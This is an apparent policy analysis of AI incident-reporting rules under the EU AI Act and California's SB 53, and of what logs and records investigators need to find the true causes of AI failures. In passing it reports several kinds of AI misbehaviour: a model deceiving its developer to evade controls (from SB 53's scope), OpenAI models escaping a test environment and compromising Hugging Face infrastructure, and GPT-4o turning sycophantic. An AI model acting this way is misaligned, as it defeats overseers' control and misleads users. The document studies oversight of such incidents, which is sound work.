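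It is hard to say whether Article 73, on incident reporting, already applies. In July 2026 the EU postponed many duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. The final text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only parts of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it took effect on 2 August 2026, although before the law passed Pinsent Masons, a law firm, had listed incident reporting among the rules facing delay. But the EU also postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

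The National Law Review reports that the duties for general-purpose models were not delayed. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents and "possible corrective measures", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has said a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies more willing to admit uncertainty.

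The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, has more detailed rules. The final version, from July 2025, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm. It also asks for updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, noted that an earlier draft required a root cause analysis but that the EU had not explained how to conduct one.

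California's SB 53 covers incidents such as a catastrophe or a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, even if no harm follows. A report must give the date and nature of the incident and whether it involved the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers can amend a report if they learn more. From 2027, the state will publish annual summaries of anonymised, combined incident information, according to McGuireWoods (2025). These summaries may be too general to show whether particular fixes worked.

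The right to revise a report matters because errors in early explanations can go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's engineers did not discover the deeper bug behind their December 2024 workaround until about eight months later. If a regulator had required a definite cause within 15 days, the engineers could only have guessed.

These laws mainly cover how an AI system caused harm and what the company did about it. A company could report both fully without showing that its corrective action ended the incident. The Commission's recent questions seem to have the same gap. In November 2026, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and how they had changed their safety practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A list of changes would answer the second question, whether or not the changes worked.

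The scope of the EU AI Act's incident-reporting rules is also uncertain. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

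### What data investigators need

Nobody can reconsider the cause of a failure if the company has deleted the evidence. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers of AI agents keep logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used, and give these to investigators on request, along with access to the system where necessary. Investigators would use this information to test whether the agent's design, its circumstances or the way it handled the task contributed to the failure.

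Records of tool failures can help a review avoid crediting the wrong fix. For example, a customer service agent may usually look up a person's past orders before giving advice, but give generic advice when it has made too many requests and the order system temporarily refuses to answer. If an engineer edited the agent's instructions during that period, the advice would improve once the order system began answering again. Without a log of the refused requests, the edit would appear to have fixed the problem.

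Ezell and colleagues also quote a suitably cautious explanation from OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model became excessively flattering after an update in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that several changes that had looked good individually "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". The company sensibly withdrew the whole update, but that left open which changes were responsible.

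Sidhu and colleagues add that companies should preserve records of their own decisions, such as changes made after release and who approved them. These records would help reviewers find other changes made around the same time as a fix. To explain a recovery, companies also need to keep logging after the failure ends and to keep some records from users or machines that did not receive the fix. Otherwise, investigators may have nothing to compare the recovery with.

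Keeping more data creates risks because an agent's logs can contain private messages or passwords. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people can sometimes identify users even after a company has removed their names. They also note that current memory systems for AI agents may not record enough to trace an incident, especially when several agents work together. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) found that no standard existed for reporting attacks on agents and proposed a list of information to collect. These proposals are plausible, but they still need testing on real incidents to show which records help investigators find the right cause.
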